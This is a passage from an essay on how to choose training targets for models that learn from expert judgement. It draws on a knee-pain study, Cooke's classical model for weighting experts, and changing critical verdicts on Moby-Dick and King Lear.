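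An outcome can also be a worse training target than an expert's judgement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper that uses the knee study as its main example, contrasts that study with an earlier algorithm that allocated extra health care. The earlier algorithm's target was what patients cost, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs are objective, but they reflect how much care people received as well as how ill they were. The paper describes the knee study as new because the study aimed to remedy a disparity and not only to detect one.

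Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) examine both pain and knee replacement across different types of the disease in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*. Explaining more of the gap in pain doesn't show that the network's scores would help close the gap in treatment. Testing that would take a trial in which some surgeons receive the scores and others don't.

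### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

In the knee study, every patient could say how much their knee hurt. Engineers who want to know how often a reactor part will fail, or volcanologists who want to know when a dome will collapse, don't have the outcome yet. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts therefore test the experts on other questions from their field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will.

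Each expert states her uncertainty about every quantity, usually by giving three values that she thinks it has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her stated uncertainty is right, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 test questions should fall in the four ranges.

Her statistical accuracy is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as hers. The analysts calculate

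2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability she gave to each range and sᵢ the share of true answers that fell in it, and look the result up in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. One whose answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4, because her ranges are too narrow, scores about 0.006.

An expert could be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher the more narrowly she concentrates her probabilities. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy falls below a threshold. In practice, accuracy affects the weight most, because it can differ a hundredfold between two experts. With a suitable threshold, an expert gets her best long-run score only by stating what she believes.

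Most experts do badly on the accuracy test. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts scored below 0.05, the usual level for rejecting a hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with acceptable accuracy. The weighted panel had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, and a panel with equal weights had the best in 3. That comparison favours the weighted panel, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. On questions the analysts held back, the weighted panel lost some of its statistical accuracy but still performed better. People who use the method produced nearly all of this evidence.

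Other ways to choose experts did worse. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the ones their colleagues ranked highest tended to perform worse. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them was about as good as weighting them equally. Skill on general-knowledge questions did not predict skill in the expert's own field.

An examination board can't simply borrow the method, because it has no essays with independently known marks. If it tested its examiners on old essays whose marks are considered settled, it would give more weight to those who agreed with earlier examiners, even where the earlier examiners were wrong. The students' later careers can't replace those marks, since they depend on far more than one essay. The classical model also scores how well experts judge their own uncertainty, which is a somewhat different skill from telling a good essay from a bad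 one.

### When only judgement can settle the matter

Literary merit has no outcome beyond what readers and critics think, but critics can still all be wrong about a book if they are missing the same evidence. The British edition of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* came out in October 1851 without the epilogue, in which the narrator survives the shipwreck. Several reviewers complained that a dead man was telling the story. They would presumably have withdrawn the complaint if they had seen the missing page, so they were wrong by their own standard. A model trained on their reviews would have learned to penalise a fault that the complete book doesn't have.

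*King Lear* is a harder case, because missing text doesn't explain why critical opinion changed. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote Shakespeare's play so that Lear and Cordelia live, and his version held the English stage for about 150 years. Samuel Johnson, who edited Shakespeare and knew the original ending, sided with the public. Cordelia's death had shocked him so much that he avoided rereading the last scenes until he had to edit them. The actor William Macready brought back Shakespeare's version in 1838, and hardly any critic would now prefer Tate's.

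One view is that Johnson's contemporaries were wrong. The essayist Joseph Addison wrote in 1711 that the play had lost half its beauty with the happy ending. If merit were simply what most critics approve, Addison would have been wrong in 1711 and right a century later, though neither the play nor his reasons had changed. Similarly, critics who come to admire a book they once dismissed usually say that they had missed something, not that their preferences have changed. This is close to Hume's idea that good judges respond to something in the work, which means a whole generation can miss it.

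The opposing view is that today's critics know nothing about *King Lear* that Johnson didn't. He wanted a play to reward virtue, and they don't mind if it doesn't. A later age may reverse their verdict too. Long survival can't settle the matter either, because Tate's version also lasted for generations. On this view, calling Johnson wrong only applies our standard to his time, and any generation that disagreed with us will seem mistaken by that standard.

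Both views fit some cases. The first is more convincing when critics can point to something that earlier readers overlooked but would have valued, and the second when people still disagree even though nothing has been overlooked. A developer can tell which case she has by showing the experts what the other side noticed and asking them to judge again, much as the retina specialists did in their discussions. If the experts change their minds, the new verdict is a better training target by their own standard. If they don't, she has to choose between two standards.

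### What a model of past verdicts preserves

A model trained on the theatre criticism of the 1780s would probably have preferred Tate's ending for King Lear, and more reviews from that decade would only have strengthened the preference. If an old standard correlates with today's at 0.8, so does a perfect model of the old standard, however many old verdicts the developers collect. Gong and colleagues saw a smaller effect within a few years, when their model trained on older articles did worse on new ones.

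Whether a dissenting view survives also depends on how the developers combine the verdicts. A majority vote on *King Lear* would have erased Addison's objection. A model that predicts each critic separately would have kept it, although nobody in 1711 could have known that he was the dissenter to follow. The same problem arose with Goldberg's psychologists, because those who differed from the group included both the best and the worst.

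A fixed standard has advantages. Students who sit an examination this year compete for the same places as those who sat it last year, so a 7 should mean the same in both years. A fixed model can keep a passing fashion among examiners from changing the standard. The board can also compare new examiners' marks with the model's on similar essays. If the examiners' marks gradually move away from the model's, the standard is probably shifting, and the board can discuss whether it wants that.

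Preserving an old standard becomes harmful when the model determines which work the experts see. Audiences could come to value Shakespeare's ending only because somebody staged it. If a theatre or journal used a model of past verdicts to screen submissions, work that the old standard undervalued would seldom reach anyone who might learn to value it. The next set of training data would then contain few favourable verdicts on such work, making the standard look more settled than it is. To guard against this, a board or journal can send its experts a random sample of all submissions, including work the model would have rejected, without telling them the model's scores.
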